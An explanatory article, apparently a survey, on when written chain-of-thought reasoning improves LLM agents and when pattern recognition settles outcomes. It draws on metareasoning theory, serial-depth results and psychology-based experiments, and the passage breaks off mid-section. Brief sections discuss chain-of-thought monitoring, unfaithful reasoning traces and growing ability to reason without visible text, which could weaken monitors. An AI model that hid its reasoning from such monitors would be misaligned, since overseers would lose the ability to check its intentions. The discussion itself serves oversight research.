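# When extended deliberation helps AI agents and when pattern recognition decides the outcome

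## Visible reasoning, agents and two ways of reaching a decision

A large language model is a computer program that generates text. Most leading models now write out some working, called a chain of thought (CoT), before they answer. This raises scores on mathematics and logic by a wide margin. On some tasks that take many steps and require tools, such as handling a customer's request or repairing software, a longer chain of thought changes the score little and sometimes lowers it. Psychologists have long studied a similar contrast in human experts, who settle some problems by working through the options and others by recognizing the kind of situation at once.

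### How a model writes, and what a chain of thought adds

Software first splits text into short pieces, or tokens, and replaces each one with a number from a fixed vocabulary. The model then runs the whole sequence through its weights, which are billions of numbers set during training, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. One of the likely tokens is added to the end of the sequence, and the computation repeats. An answer of 200 tokens therefore takes 200 passes through the weights, as Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* (2026) explains. The text grows with each pass, but the weights stay the same whatever the user asks.

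Writing things down can help a model because the text becomes part of the input to every later pass. Once the model has written "February has 29 days in 2028", it can use that sentence just as it would a file or a user's question. It can therefore spread a calculation that is too long for one pass over many. Researchers first got models to do this by prompting alone, either by showing them a few worked examples or by adding the words "Let's think step by step".

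Developers now train models to do it. The Chinese company DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, published an unusually full account of the method. Its model R1-Zero wrote 16 responses to each training question, and simple rules scored them. A response earned reward for a correct final answer (in programming, for code that passed a set of tests) and for putting the working between two markers. The training then compared each response with the other 15. If $r_i$ is the reward of response $i$, its advantage is

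$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

and the training made responses with a positive advantage more probable and the others less so. Suppose that 4 of the 16 are correct, and leave the format reward aside. Each correct response then has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 are correct, none stands out and the question has nothing to teach.

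During this training, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its responses also grew steadily longer, to hundreds and then thousands of tokens, and came to include checks and changes of approach that nobody had programmed in. Because the training also changed the model's weights, we cannot tell from these figures alone how much of the gain came from longer reasoning and how much from a better underlying model.

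The reward also did not depend on the content of the model's written reasoning, so training could reinforce any text that made a correct answer more likely, whether or not it accurately described how the model reached that answer. R1-Zero sometimes mixed English and Chinese within one chain of thought. When DeepSeek-AI added a reward for keeping to one language, the reasoning became easier to read, but performance fell slightly.

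Users of a reasoning model can usually choose an effort setting. The programmer Ronacher (2026) points out in *What Is Reasoning* that in the openly available model GPT-OSS, this setting is a line in the model's instructions that reads "Reasoning: low", and training has taught the model how to respond to it. Anthropic's documentation page *Effort* describes five levels from "low" to "max" and calls the setting a behavioral signal rather than a strict token budget. The setting affects everything the model writes, so at higher effort Claude reasons at greater length, reads more files, runs more tests and makes more tool calls. Comparing two effort settings therefore means comparing different amounts of action as well as reasoning.

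### The agent loop, with a failing test

An agent is a model that works in a loop with tools. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop inside OpenAI's programming agent. The surrounding software sends the model a prompt with the user's request and a list of tools. The model writes either a final reply, which ends the loop, or a tool call, a short structured text that names a tool and what to do with it. After a tool call, the software runs the tool, adds the output to the end of the prompt and queries the model again. According to Anthropic, a simple question may need two or three rounds, and a large change to a program can take dozens of calls.

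Take a hotel's booking program with a function that counts the nights of a stay. One of its tests enters a stay from 28 February to 1 March 2028 and checks that the function returns 2. It returns 1. A user asks an agent to fix this. The agent runs the test and the error message joins its prompt. It opens the file, and the code joins the prompt as well. At this point there are at least three possible causes:

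- The program's table of month lengths gives February 28 days in every year, and 2028 is a leap year.
- The function loses a night whenever a stay crosses the end of any month.
- The function is right and the test is wrong.

The agent could now think for longer, following the code line by line with the two dates and writing down each intermediate value. Thinking is enough to rule out the third cause. The guest sleeps there on the 28th and the 29th, so 2 is correct and the test is sound. To tell the first two causes apart, the agent could keep reading the code or run the function once on a stay from 30 April to 2 May. If that returns 2, the problem is not month ends in general.

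After the repair, the agent again could either conclude by reasoning that the new code works or run the test, which takes one short call and shows whether the code passes. Writing out its reasoning sometimes leads a model to skip such a call. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes runs in which a model solved the whole problem in its written reasoning and never called the tool that would have checked its work. The paper also reports that when the model did not reason first, it guessed too early and called the wrong tools.

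An agent's repair can pass a test and still be wrong. Suppose the repair treats every year divisible by four as a leap year. The test passes, but the program will be wrong in 2100, which is divisible by four and is not a leap year. Running the same test again will never reveal the error, though a minute's thought might.

### Recognition and deliberation

A programmer who has repaired many booking systems may see "28 February" in the test and go straight to the table of month lengths, because the case resembles earlier ones and brings the likely repair to mind. She is using recognition, which means reaching a decision by matching the situation to patterns learned earlier, without comparing options step by step. A beginner with the same test might use deliberation, which means reaching a decision by generating, simulating or comparing options in successive steps. The beginner might list the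 possible causes, work out what each would produce and rule them out in turn.

Neither method is better. Recognition is fast but only as good as the experience behind it, so it can go badly wrong when a new case merely resembles an old one. Most real decisions mix the two. The beginner needs some recognition to list possible causes, and the expert may well check her first idea before she changes any code.

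A model relies on recognition when its weights produce the right tool call directly from the prompt. It deliberates when it works through a series of intermediate results to reach the call. Anthropic makes a similar distinction for its customers. It compares a large model at low effort to five minutes with an expert who has seen similar problems before, and a smaller model at high effort to a whole afternoon with a good generalist, who reads everything and runs the tests but recognizes less from experience. This is a vendor's analogy rather than a measurement, but it matches how these products behave in use, where some failures call for more work on the problem and others for a model that knows more.

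Whether a model writes any text is not a reliable way to tell deliberation from pattern recognition. A chess player can calculate silently, and a model has room to do so too, because a single pass through its weights is a long series of operations, each using the results of earlier ones. This capacity appears to be growing. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave models mathematics problems to answer without any written steps. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). No model that AISI had tested before got beyond problems that would take about 6 minutes.

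Researchers call this no-CoT ability. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that it improves as base models get better at predicting unseen text, and that some changes to a model's architecture also improve it. Models may have solved some of those 40-minute problems by recognizing their close resemblance to problems in the training data. Even so, the absence of written reasoning is poor evidence that a model did not deliberate.

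A long written record can also mislead, by making a choice reached through recognition look like the result of deliberation. An agent might settle on the month table in the first pass after it reads the code, then write three paragraphs that appear to weigh all the causes. The recorded text of a run is called its reasoning trace, and the trace's faithfulness is the degree to which it reflects what produced an action.

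### Three things that "reasoning adds little" can mean

People who report that reasoning adds little to an agent's work may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one often does not support another.

They may mean that the score is the same with reasoning switched off. Showing this requires running the same model on the same tasks with the same tools, both with and without reasoning, enough times to detect a modest difference. *CT0* (2026) includes a comparison of this kind on 171 cybersecurity subtasks. The model alias3-max solved 97 of them with reasoning at maximum effort and 96 without, while Mistral Large 4 solved 93 both times. The gap was larger on the 40 complete challenges to which the subtasks belong, where alias3-max finished 17 with reasoning and 13 without. Because each subtask was attempted only once, either result could hide a real difference of several points or be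 due to luck.

Turning reasoning off also may not stop a model from reasoning. Ronacher reports that some older models, with their reasoning disabled, wrote their thoughts into the command-line tool instead. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* warns that Claude can skip reasoning on steps that only process a tool's output, even at the highest effort. A careful study therefore measures how much reasoning took place. Outsiders can no longer run the usual comparison with reasoning on and off for several of the strongest models, because OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reject requests to turn reasoning off.

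A different claim is that scores stop rising as effort increases. Testing this requires running the same tasks at several effort levels, not just with reasoning on and off, and the tasks must be hard enough to leave room for improvement. Anthropic tells users of Claude Fable 5.2 that "high", the third of five levels, already gives most of the gain, and that "max" often adds only a little. Such a plateau is compatible with a large benefit from the first stretch of reasoning. It may also result from how an agent uses its computation. *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026) gave agents increasing amounts of test-time compute, which is computation used while a model works on a task rather than during training. Ordinary agents often levelled off, while an agent with an explicit step for deciding what to compute next kept improving over the same range.

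The remaining claim is that the trace does not influence the decision. Scores cannot establish this, because reasoning that turns ten right answers wrong and ten wrong answers right changes twenty decisions but leaves the score the same. Testing the claim requires altering the trace itself. In the booking example, a researcher could stop the agent just before its repair, replace the passage that names the month table as the cause with one that names the handling of month ends, and see which lines of code the agent then edits. If it still repairs the table, the passage probably did not determine the repair. Deleting the passage is a less clean test because it also removes passes through the weights, which might help regardless of the wording. Either experiment requires the full trace. OpenAI does not return the text of its models' reasoning to customers, and Anthropic returns a summary or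 nothing, so outside researchers depend largely on models whose weights are public.

### Oversight and prediction

Developers commonly use one AI agent to monitor another by reading its actions and reasoning text, as AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes. Korbak and colleagues argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) that such a monitor can catch an intention to misbehave, but they warn that the method is imperfect and may not last. If the reasoning text doesn't affect what the agent does, the monitor has much less useful evidence.

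Whether agents succeed through deliberation or pattern recognition also affects predictions about which tasks they will be able to complete. The research organization METR tracks progress by time horizon, which its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines as the length of task, in hours of a human expert's work, that an agent is predicted to complete at a given success rate, usually 50%. If deliberation lengthens the horizon, people can get an existing model to complete longer tasks by paying for more computation, but if pattern recognition does, they will mostly have to wait for a better-trained model.

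## Theory: what further thinking can and cannot add

Thinking takes time and money, and it affects the outcome only if it changes what the agent does. In their 1991 book *Do the Right Thing*, the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald built a theory of when to stop thinking from this observation. The theory predates language models and applies to any person or machine that must choose with limited time. Liu (1999), who summarized a chapter of the book, writes that an agent should skip computations that take more time than they are worth and those that cannot make a difference.

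### The value of computation

Suppose an agent has beliefs $b$ about how good each action $a$ is, so that $\mathbb{E}[U(a)\mid b]$ is the payoff it expects from $a$. A computation $c$, such as a line of reasoning or a simulated chess move, changes those beliefs to $b'$. The agent cannot know beforehand what it will conclude, but it can attach probabilities to the possible conclusions. De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, write the value of computation as

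$$\text{VOC}(c,b) = \mathbb{E}_{P(b'\mid c)}\left[\max_{a'} \mathbb{E}[U(a')\mid b'] - \max_{a}\mathbb{E}[U(a)\mid b]\right] - \text{cost}(c)$$

The value of a computation is the expected payoff of the action that looks best after thinking, minus that of the action that looks best now, minus any loss from the thinking itself. The agent should carry out the computation with the highest value, and act once no computation has a positive value.

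Take a programming agent with two possible repairs. Repair A succeeds with probability 0.70 and repair B with 0.60, and success is worth 1. Thinking costs 0.02 and has a one-in-ten chance of showing that B's probability is really 0.90. (In the other nine cases the estimate for B slips to about 0.57, which keeps the average at 0.60.) The agent switches to B in the one case and stays with A in the nine:

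$$0.1 \times 0.90 + 0.9 \times 0.70 - 0.70 - 0.02 = 0$$

The gain from thinking exactly offsets the 0.02 lost to it. Much thinking results in a net loss. If the agent could at most learn that B's probability is 0.69, it would choose A whatever it concluded, so it would lose the 0.02 even though its estimates had improved. Thinking helps most when the leading options are close and the agent is unsure about them. Researchers can test this prediction against how long chess players spend on each move.

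If we ignore the resources it uses, thinking can never have a negative expected value in this formula, because the agent can always stay with A. This holds only if the new beliefs are right on average, which nothing guarantees for a language model's written reasoning. Suppose a model's reasoning wrongly concludes, one time in ten, that B has a probability of 0.90 when it is still 0.60. The agent then switches to the worse repair in those cases, and its overall success rate falls from 0.70 to 0.69, even before we count the resources used.

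Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012), in *Selecting Computations*, worked out how much thinking a decision can deserve. If each computation costs $c$, the best policy performs an expected number of computations $N$ that satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}[N] \le \frac{1}{c}\left(\mathbb{E}[\max_i U_i] - \max_i \mathbb{E}[U_i]\right)$$

The bracket is the value of perfect information, or what the agent would gain by knowing in advance which actions work. If the two repairs succeed independently, at least one works with probability $1 - 0.30 \times 0.40 = 0.88$. Perfect information is therefore worth $0.88 - 0.70 = 0.18$, and at 0.02 a step the best policy takes at most nine steps on average. It can still take many more on a single decision. Hay and colleagues describe a case in which the evidence keeps balancing out, so the best policy has a small chance of continuing past any given number of steps.

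A simple rule is to think for another step only if that step's expected benefit exceeds the penalty for taking it. Hay and colleagues proved that this rule never continues when the best policy would stop. However, it often stops too early, because changing a decision may take several steps. Suppose an agent currently prefers option A, worth 0.70, and each step carries a penalty of 0.02. The agent needs two steps to find out, with probability 0.3, that option B is worth 0.90, and the first step alone reveals nothing. Taking only the first step loses 0.02, but taking both raises the expected value by 0.06 for a total penalty of 0.04. *Learning to select computations* (2017) therefore defines the value of a computation by assuming that the agent continues optimally afterwards. For the same reason, an experiment that finds no gain from giving a model slightly more reasoning cannot rule out a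 gain from much more.

The theory had an early success in game-playing. Russell and Wefald (1989), in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, report that their Othello program soundly beat a standard search program while examining significantly fewer positions, although both evaluated positions in the same way. But deciding what to think about also takes computation, and *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) warns that doing it perfectly can take more computation than it saves.

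De Sabbata and colleagues turned the formula into a training signal for language models. For a question $x$ with correct answer $y$, they scored a chain of thought $z$ by how much it raised the model's probability $\pi$ of giving that answer, less a charge for its length $l(z)$:

$$R = \log \pi(y\mid z,x) - \log \pi(y\mid x) - \gamma\, l(z)$$

Researchers had Llama-3.1-8B write four chains of reasoning for each question, then trained it on those that scored above the question's average. After five rounds, it wrote an average of 146 tokens per answer, compared with 215 after training with a common method that selects chains only by whether their answers are correct. Accuracy was 63.5% with the first method and 61.9% with the second, a difference within the margin of error, so about a third of the text in the longer answers was unnecessary. Calculating the score requires the correct answer,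 which the model doesn't have when it is used after training. Training can therefore only teach it to reason longer on the kinds of questions where longer reasoning helped before.

### Thinking and looking

Now let the agent run a test instead. The test also costs 0.02, and it shows whether repair A works before the agent commits to it. With probability 0.70 it works and the agent uses it. Otherwise the agent falls back on B:

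$$0.70 \times 1 + 0.30 \times 0.60 - 0.02 = 0.86$$

The test takes the same resources as the thinking that yielded no net gain, but it raises expected success from 0.70 to 0.86. This assumes that B still has a 0.60 chance of working when A fails. Both repairs might rest on the same misunderstanding, and if that lowers B's chance to 0.30, expected success is 0.77, still well above 0.70.

The test does so much better because its result comes from outside the agent. In the 1960s, Ronald Howard developed the economics of information, which gives a way to calculate the value of facts that a decision-maker obtains from the world. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* applies the same reasoning to information that comes from thinking. Thinking can draw out what the prompt and the weights already imply, which may be a great deal, but it cannot supply a fact found only in the environment.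 Suppose a guest in the booking program from the introduction checks in at one in the morning. Whether the hotel charges for the night before depends on its policy. If neither the code nor the prompt contains that policy, the agent will still have to guess after an hour of reasoning.

Some tool results are less informative than they look. When the agent runs the booking function on a second stay, it could have worked out the result from the code. Running the function only spares the agent that deliberation and the mistakes it might make in it.

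Gathering information can also have side effects. *Correct Answers, Closed Gates* (2026), which studies agents that operate a computer through its screen, points out that an agent may have to act on its environment to observe it. For example, clicking a button to see whether a payment form works may send the payment. Thinking beforehand becomes more valuable when a test has irreversible effects.

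The speed of the tools matters too. *Timely Machine* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested six sizes of the Qwen3 model on timed text adventure games, adding delays of up to about 50 seconds to each action. Without a delay, the model with 8 billion weights beat those with 14 and 32 billion in the game *Detective* at time limits of 50 to 120 seconds, because it got through more rounds. With the longest delay, all the models played a similar number of rounds and the largest did best in all four games. The experiment varied the size of the model, so it is only indirect evidence about reasoning, but it fits the theory that an agent should look often when looking takes little time and think harder about each action when it takes longer.

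### Serial depth

Even when thinking adds no new facts, writing it down spreads a calculation over many passes. How much that helps depends on how many operations a model can perform one after another in a single pass. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which consist of a stack of layers. Each layer works on the output of the one below, and within a layer most of the work happens in parallel. A model with 60 layers goes through 60 rounds for every token, however hard the question is. (Experimental models with recurrent depth, which run some layers repeatedly, are an exception.)

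To find the final order of five cups in a row after a long list of shuffles, a person would apply the shuffles in turn. A model that must answer at once has to work through the whole list within its fixed number of layers. If it can write down the order after every shuffle, it has to apply only one shuffle in each pass through those layers.

*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proves a general version of this. It compares transformers with Boolean circuits, which are networks of simple gates such as AND and NOT. A transformer that writes $T$ intermediate tokens can simulate any circuit with $T$ gates. At each step it looks up the inputs of the next gate, computes the gate's output and writes it down. Writing the output down resets the depth, because a value that took a hundred steps to compute enters the next pass as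 ordinary input.

The amount of writing matters. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out what different amounts make possible for an input of $n$ tokens:

| Written steps | Problems a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in the class TC⁰, which parallel circuits of fixed depth can solve |
| About $\log n$ | At most those that a computer can solve with very little memory (the class L) |
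| About $n$ | At least all those that a finite-state machine can solve, including the cups |
| A polynomial in $n$, such as $n^2$ | Exactly those that a computer can solve in polynomial time (the class P) |

A few words before the answer therefore add little power in theory, while writing that grows in proportion to the input adds a lot.

It is easy to read too much into these theorems. The claims that a transformer cannot do something without written steps mostly depend on conjectures in complexity theory, such as the conjecture that TC⁰ is smaller than the class of problems that includes the cups. They also concern whether a model can answer perfectly as inputs grow without limit. A model can combine a thousand shuffles in about ten rounds by merging neighboring shuffles in pairs, then merging the results in pairs, and so on. A network with 60 layers has enough layers for that, so the limit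 applies only to far longer lists.

The positive results involve idealized networks. Merrill and Sabharwal assume a simplified form of attention and a slightly modified normalization step, and Li and colleagues allow a different network for each input length. Both papers show that suitable weights exist, but Merrill and Sabharwal stress that training may not find them.

Li and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on several such problems. On a version of the cups problem, models without written steps mostly scored about 20%, no better than guessing among five options. Models with written steps did far better, even with few layers. The researchers also trained comparison models to predict the intermediate results without using them as input. These did much worse, so the advantage cannot have come from the extra information in the training data alone. But the researchers designed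 the steps themselves and measured how well the models could continue them, which is easier than inventing a useful chain of thought.

We can also estimate how much a real model can do between two written tokens. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, counted the longest sequence of elementary operations, such as additions, that a model performs without producing readable text. Their upper bounds for Google's Gemma 3 models run from 4,490 operations for the smallest they examined to 11,662 for the largest. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, use a slightly different count and give an approximate formula for a standard transformer with $L$ layers, width $d$ and a text of $S$ tokens:

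$$\text{depth} \approx L\,(4\lceil \log_2 d\rceil + \lceil \log_2 S\rceil + 17)$$

A model with 60 layers, a width of 8,192 and a context of 131,072 tokens can perform 5,160 operations in a row per token. Doubling the width adds only 240. Writing 1,000 tokens before answering allows about five million, so writing is by far the easier way to get more sequential computation. Still, the thousands of operations available without writing may be plenty for choosing which file to open.

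Sheffield and colleagues report that depth has grown slowly in open models. They also quote OpenAI's chief scientist as saying that the depth of its frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. They think Astra may still be two or three times as deep as the models just before it. Greater depth could explain part of Astra's jump in ability without chain of thought, but training probably also increased the amount of useful computation in each forward pass.

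### How training turns deliberation into recognition

An agent that has worked through the same kind of problem many times should be able to replace slow deliberation with knowledge that produces the same decision faster. Russell and Wefald's book calls this compilation, as Furcy (1999) notes.

A language model can first work through many cases in writing. Developers then keep the runs that succeeded, remove some or all of the written working, and train the model to produce the successful action directly from the situation. Each round makes that action more probable as a first response. Sheffield and colleagues cite 2024 work by Deng and others that aims to train models to perform several steps of a chain of thought in one pass. Such training doesn't change the depth of the pass, so the model can only learn to do in one pass a calculation that fits within that depth. The training also cannot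 store a fact that varies from hotel to hotel.

The shorter chains that De Sabbata and colleagues obtained may be an example of this, or their training may simply have removed text that never helped. We can't tell which from length alone. In either case, comparing a trained model with its reasoning on and off measures only what deliberation still adds. Deliberation may also have contributed earlier, by producing the successful runs from which the model learned to answer directly.

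Training data also affect which conclusions a model can reach in one step. *Why think step by step?* (Prystawski, Li and Goodman, 2023) gives the example of a question about the climate of France's capital. An encyclopedia's page on France names the capital, and its page on Paris describes the climate, but few pages connect France directly to the climate of Paris. A model that first writes "the capital of France is Paris" can combine two facts it learned separately.

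They proved this for a simple case, a chain of variables in which the training data shows only neighboring variables together. Suppose rain makes a wet road 90% likely, and a bus is late 90% of the time on a wet road and 10% on a dry one. Given rain, the bus is late with probability $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82$. A model never trained on rain and late buses together has no basis for a direct estimate, and in the theorem it outputs 0.50. If its estimate for each link is halfway between the truth and even odds, estimating through the road's condition gives $0.7 \times 0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.3 = 0.58$, which is closer to 0.82.

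Prystawski and colleagues then trained small transformers on artificial worlds of 100 linked variables, making sure that certain pairs never appeared together in the training examples. When the examples covered small neighborhoods of related variables, intermediate steps made the estimates for those pairs much more accurate. Irrelevant steps did not help. Intermediate steps also brought no substantial gain when each example showed nearly all the variables. For pairs the model had seen together in neighborhood training, direct answers were almost perfect.

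These were tiny models in simple worlds, with no training to reason, but the result suggests when reasoning should help an agent. A common error message appears next to its usual repair in many documents, so the model can go directly from the error to the repair. Reasoning helps more when a bug comes from a quirk of one library combined with a setting described elsewhere.

### Small gains over many steps

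A small benefit or harm at each step can matter a great deal in a long task. If all 50 steps of a task must go right, an agent that is 99% reliable per step succeeds with probability $0.99^{50}$, or about 61%. Raising per-step reliability to 99.5% increases the chance of success to about 78%, while lowering it to 98.5% reduces that chance to about 47%.

This assumes that errors are independent and that the agent never recovers from one. If it repairs half of its errors, the improvement from 99% to 99.5% raises success from 78% to 88%, a smaller but still useful gain.

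Improvements of this size are hard to detect by measuring individual steps. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between per-step success rates of 99% and 99.5%, a researcher would need about 4,700 steps in each condition. With complete 50-step tasks, about 110 runs in each condition would be enough. In the cybersecurity comparison described in the introduction, reasoning helped alias3-max more on complete challenges than on the subtasks within them. Compounding could explain this difference, though it could also be due to chance.

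The penalty for thinking also adds up. At 0.02 per step, as in the repair example, thinking before all 50 steps would cancel the whole value of the task. The gain of 17 percentage points justifies a penalty of at most about 0.0035 per step. An agent does better if it thinks only at steps where it is likely to change its mind for good reason.

### Four explanations for small gains

The theory suggests four reasons why reasoning might add little to an agent's score. All four can apply at different steps of a single run, so the best tests stop the agent at particular decisions and sample its next action many times, with and without reasoning.

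**The first choice is already right.** Further thought cannot improve the action if the agent recognizes the situation, perhaps because training has taught it to produce directly what it once had to reason out. In that case, the agent should mostly choose the same action with and without reasoning, and that action should work. Checking that it works is necessary because a model that sticks to a bad first choice is just as consistent. Reasoning should help more on tasks unlike those in training, and less as a model gets more practice with one kind of task.

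If an agent lacks information it needs, such as a hotel's policy on late arrivals, longer reasoning will produce more elaborate guesses but about the same success rate. Putting the policy in the prompt should raise success immediately, whether or not the agent reasons. Extra tool calls should also help if they retrieve the policy.

**Actions and tool outputs already serve as external working.** In the proof by Li and colleagues, an intermediate result helps because it becomes input to the next pass, and it could equally be in a tool call, a saved file or a program's output. The content matters, though. Li and colleagues refer to an earlier experiment in which a model wrote only dots, as many as the working would have needed, and did no better than when it answered directly. A researcher can test this explanation by removing tools, such as a calculator, that only compute what the agent could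 have worked out itself. Reasoning should then help again. If the agent struggles only without tools that fetch outside facts, it lacked information. If the explanation is right, agents with reasoning turned off should also put their working elsewhere, like the older models that wrote their thoughts into the command-line tool.

**Putting the problem into words does harm.** A model may recognize the right action and then switch to a wrong one because its written reasoning gives too much weight to whatever is easy to state. If so, reasoning should turn right choices into wrong ones more often than choices change that way by chance across repeated runs without reasoning. Delay can also cause errors, since an agent that reasons at length may run out of time or room for tool calls. To separate the two effects, researchers can lift those limits and compare reasoning with a condition in which the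 agent writes meaningless filler of the same length. If reasoning overturns right choices and filler does not, the content of the reasoning is causing the harm.

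## Experiments on single questions: where written reasoning raises or lowers accuracy

Researchers can measure what written reasoning adds by giving a model the same question twice, once asking for an immediate answer and once letting it reason first. If the model has no tools and the question contains everything it needs, any difference in accuracy beyond chance comes from the reasoning. Researchers have made well over a thousand such comparisons. Reasoning raises accuracy a great deal when the answer depends on exact calculation and much less elsewhere, and it lowers accuracy on some tasks.

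### Gains from prompted reasoning

*To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024) pooled 1,218 early comparisons between a chain of thought and a direct answer. They came from 110 papers, selected from 4,642 at three 2024 conferences. The average gain from a chain of thought was 14.2 percentage points on symbolic tasks, such as sorting words or finding the shortest path through a network, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, models averaged 56.8% with a chain of thought and 56.1% without. Even this small difference overstates the advantage of a chain of thought, because it uses more computation than a single direct answer.

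The researchers' own tests of 14 models on 20 datasets showed the same pattern as the published comparisons, which may lean toward successes. Accuracy gains from written reasoning reached 66.9 points on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, but were close to zero on questions about common sense and reading comprehension. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, up to 95% of the improvement came from questions where the question or the model's response contained an equals sign.

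To find out why, Sprague and colleagues separated planning from execution. Suppose a count of 48 people is 20% too high. The plan is to divide 48 by 1.2, and execution is doing the division to get 40. They had models write the plan as a short program or a set of logical formulas, and then either answer at once, work through the plan in writing, or pass it to software that computed the result. Most of the gain came from working through the plan in writing, and little came from having the plan. Using the software was usually more accurate still. Prompted reasoning mainly helped models keep track of intermediate results, as we would expect from the theory of serial depth.

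The models in that study were prompted to reason. Later models were trained to reason with reinforcement learning, which seems to have made them more reliable from the start of a response. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) estimated, at each step of a response, how likely the model was to reach the right answer. With thinking mode on, 61% of responses had a high chance of success from the first step on, compared with 24% with it off. The paper concludes that thinking leaves more problems effectively solved before the response begins, but this is too strong, because the first-step estimate already includes the effect of all the reasoning still to come. A model that needs 2,000 tokens to solve a problem, and reliably uses them well, would score just as high. The figures do suggest that little of the improvement comes from responses that start badly and recover.

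### Tasks on which thinking in words harms people

Outside mathematics, Sprague and colleagues found nothing that predicted when a chain of thought would help. In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) used psychology to predict when it would hurt. They gave language models enlarged versions of six experiments in which people had done worse after thinking in words. On three of the six, most models also did worse when they used a chain of thought.

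One was an artificial grammar test. People study strings of letters generated by hidden rules and then judge whether new strings fit. They can learn to do this without being able to state the rules, and in the human experiment, those who had to verbalize did worse. Liu and colleagues built 100 grammars and 4,400 problems. In each problem, the model saw 15 valid strings and judged another, which was either valid or had one letter replaced. Guessing would score 50%.

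Another task came from a 1990 experiment by Schooler and Engstler-Schooler. People who described a face in words were then worse at picking it out from similar ones, an effect known as verbal overshadowing. Many laboratories jointly repeated the experiment in 2014 and found the effect again, though its size depended heavily on when participants gave the description. On their conference poster, Liu and colleagues suggest that this happens because we recognize faces largely by how the features are arranged but tend to describe the features one at a time. In their version, models had to match a generated face to one of five candidates. All five fitted the same description of race, gender, age group, eye color and hair, so a verbal description did not help tell them apart.

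In the remaining experiment, people learned to sort vehicles into two groups, with feedback after every guess. One feature predicted the right group 80% of the time, and another was unique to each vehicle. People who had to explain the groupings tended to look for a general rule, and the exceptions slowed their learning. Models could go through each list of ten vehicles up to 15 times and could read all their earlier guesses and the feedback.

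The figures below show results without and then with a chain of thought. For vehicles, lower is better.

| Model | Grammar: accuracy | Faces: accuracy | Vehicles: passes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.5% → 64.4% | 64.0% → 51.2% | 2.9 → 12.5 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 70.7% → 62.7% | 44.0% → 29.6% | 2.4 → 5.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65.9% → 67.7% | 97.8% → 94.8% | 2.3 → 6.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 68.0% → 62.0% | 66.0% → 54.6% | not tested |

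The headline figure from Liu and colleagues, a drop of 36.3 points on the grammar task, is harder to interpret. It compares OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview with GPT-4o answering directly, because nobody outside OpenAI could switch off o1-preview's reasoning. Differences between the two models may explain some of the gap. The 23-point drop when GPT-4o reasoned in writing instead of answering directly is cleaner evidence.

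The vehicle task gives the best clue to what goes wrong. With a chain of thought, GPT-4o got stuck at about eight vehicles out of ten, even though the correct answers to all ten were in its prompt. Eight is also the number that the tempting rule gets right. A strongly worded instruction to match license plates raised the models' performance with a chain of thought to the level of direct answering. The harm therefore came from the models reasoning about the wrong thing by default, not from writing as such.

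On the other three tasks, reasoning first affected people and models differently. People who first explain how two contradictory statements could both be true become worse at noticing the contradiction. GPT-4o's accuracy on one set of such statements rose from 53% to 94% when it reasoned in writing. Liu and colleagues attribute this difference to the logic in its training data, since the human participants had no logical training. But Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Opus, which did relatively well when answering directly, mostly got somewhat worse with written reasoning.

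In another experiment, people saw two cups of different widths and judged how much water the second needed for both to spill at the same tilt. They did better when they imagined tilting the cups than when they reasoned in words. Models have no experience of holding cups, and reasoning made no significant difference to their answers.

In the last experiment, people chose among four apartments after reading 48 statements, each shown for four seconds. Those who deliberated chose worse than those the researchers distracted. Models can reread every statement, and reasoning mostly helped them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy rose from 81% to 95% on the sets where the best apartment stood out most. Llama 3.1 70B did much worse with reasoning, but largely because it often failed to give an answer.

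To check whether three out of six was luck, Liu and colleagues drew 100,000 random samples of 50 from 378 of Sprague and colleagues' comparisons. None had an average loss as large as that of Liu and colleagues' own 50 results, which shows that the tasks are clearly unusual. But the 50 results come from only six tasks, with several models on each, so they are weaker evidence that human experiments can predict a model's failures in general.

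Disrupting a learned pattern can also be useful. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) started from the idea that tests of implicit bias detect the same kind of statistical learning as the grammar task. Reasoning reduced the measured bias in some cases, but the experiments also found important limits to that explanation. *BrainBench* (2026) found mixed effects on common-sense questions. Extended thinking helped a model work out what a speaker meant when the literal wording was misleading. On trick questions about wording and questions about everyday physics, the model sometimes started with the right answer and then reasoned its way to a wrong one.

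### Making a model reason for longer

As a single reasoning model writes more, its accuracy often rises and then falls, according to the survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026). The survey also describes reasoning models that write tens or even hundreds of times as much as ordinary models on trivial problems, with hardly any gain.

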